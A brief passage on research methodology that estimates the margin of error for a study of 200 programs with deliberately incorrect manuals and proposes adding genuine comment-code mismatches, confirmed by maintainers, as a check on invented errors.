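Asking one question about each of 200 programs with incorrect manuals would give w a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points. Invented errors may differ from real ones, so the researchers should add a smaller set of genuine mismatches, like those Xu and colleagues found between comments and code, and ask the maintainers which source is right in each case.
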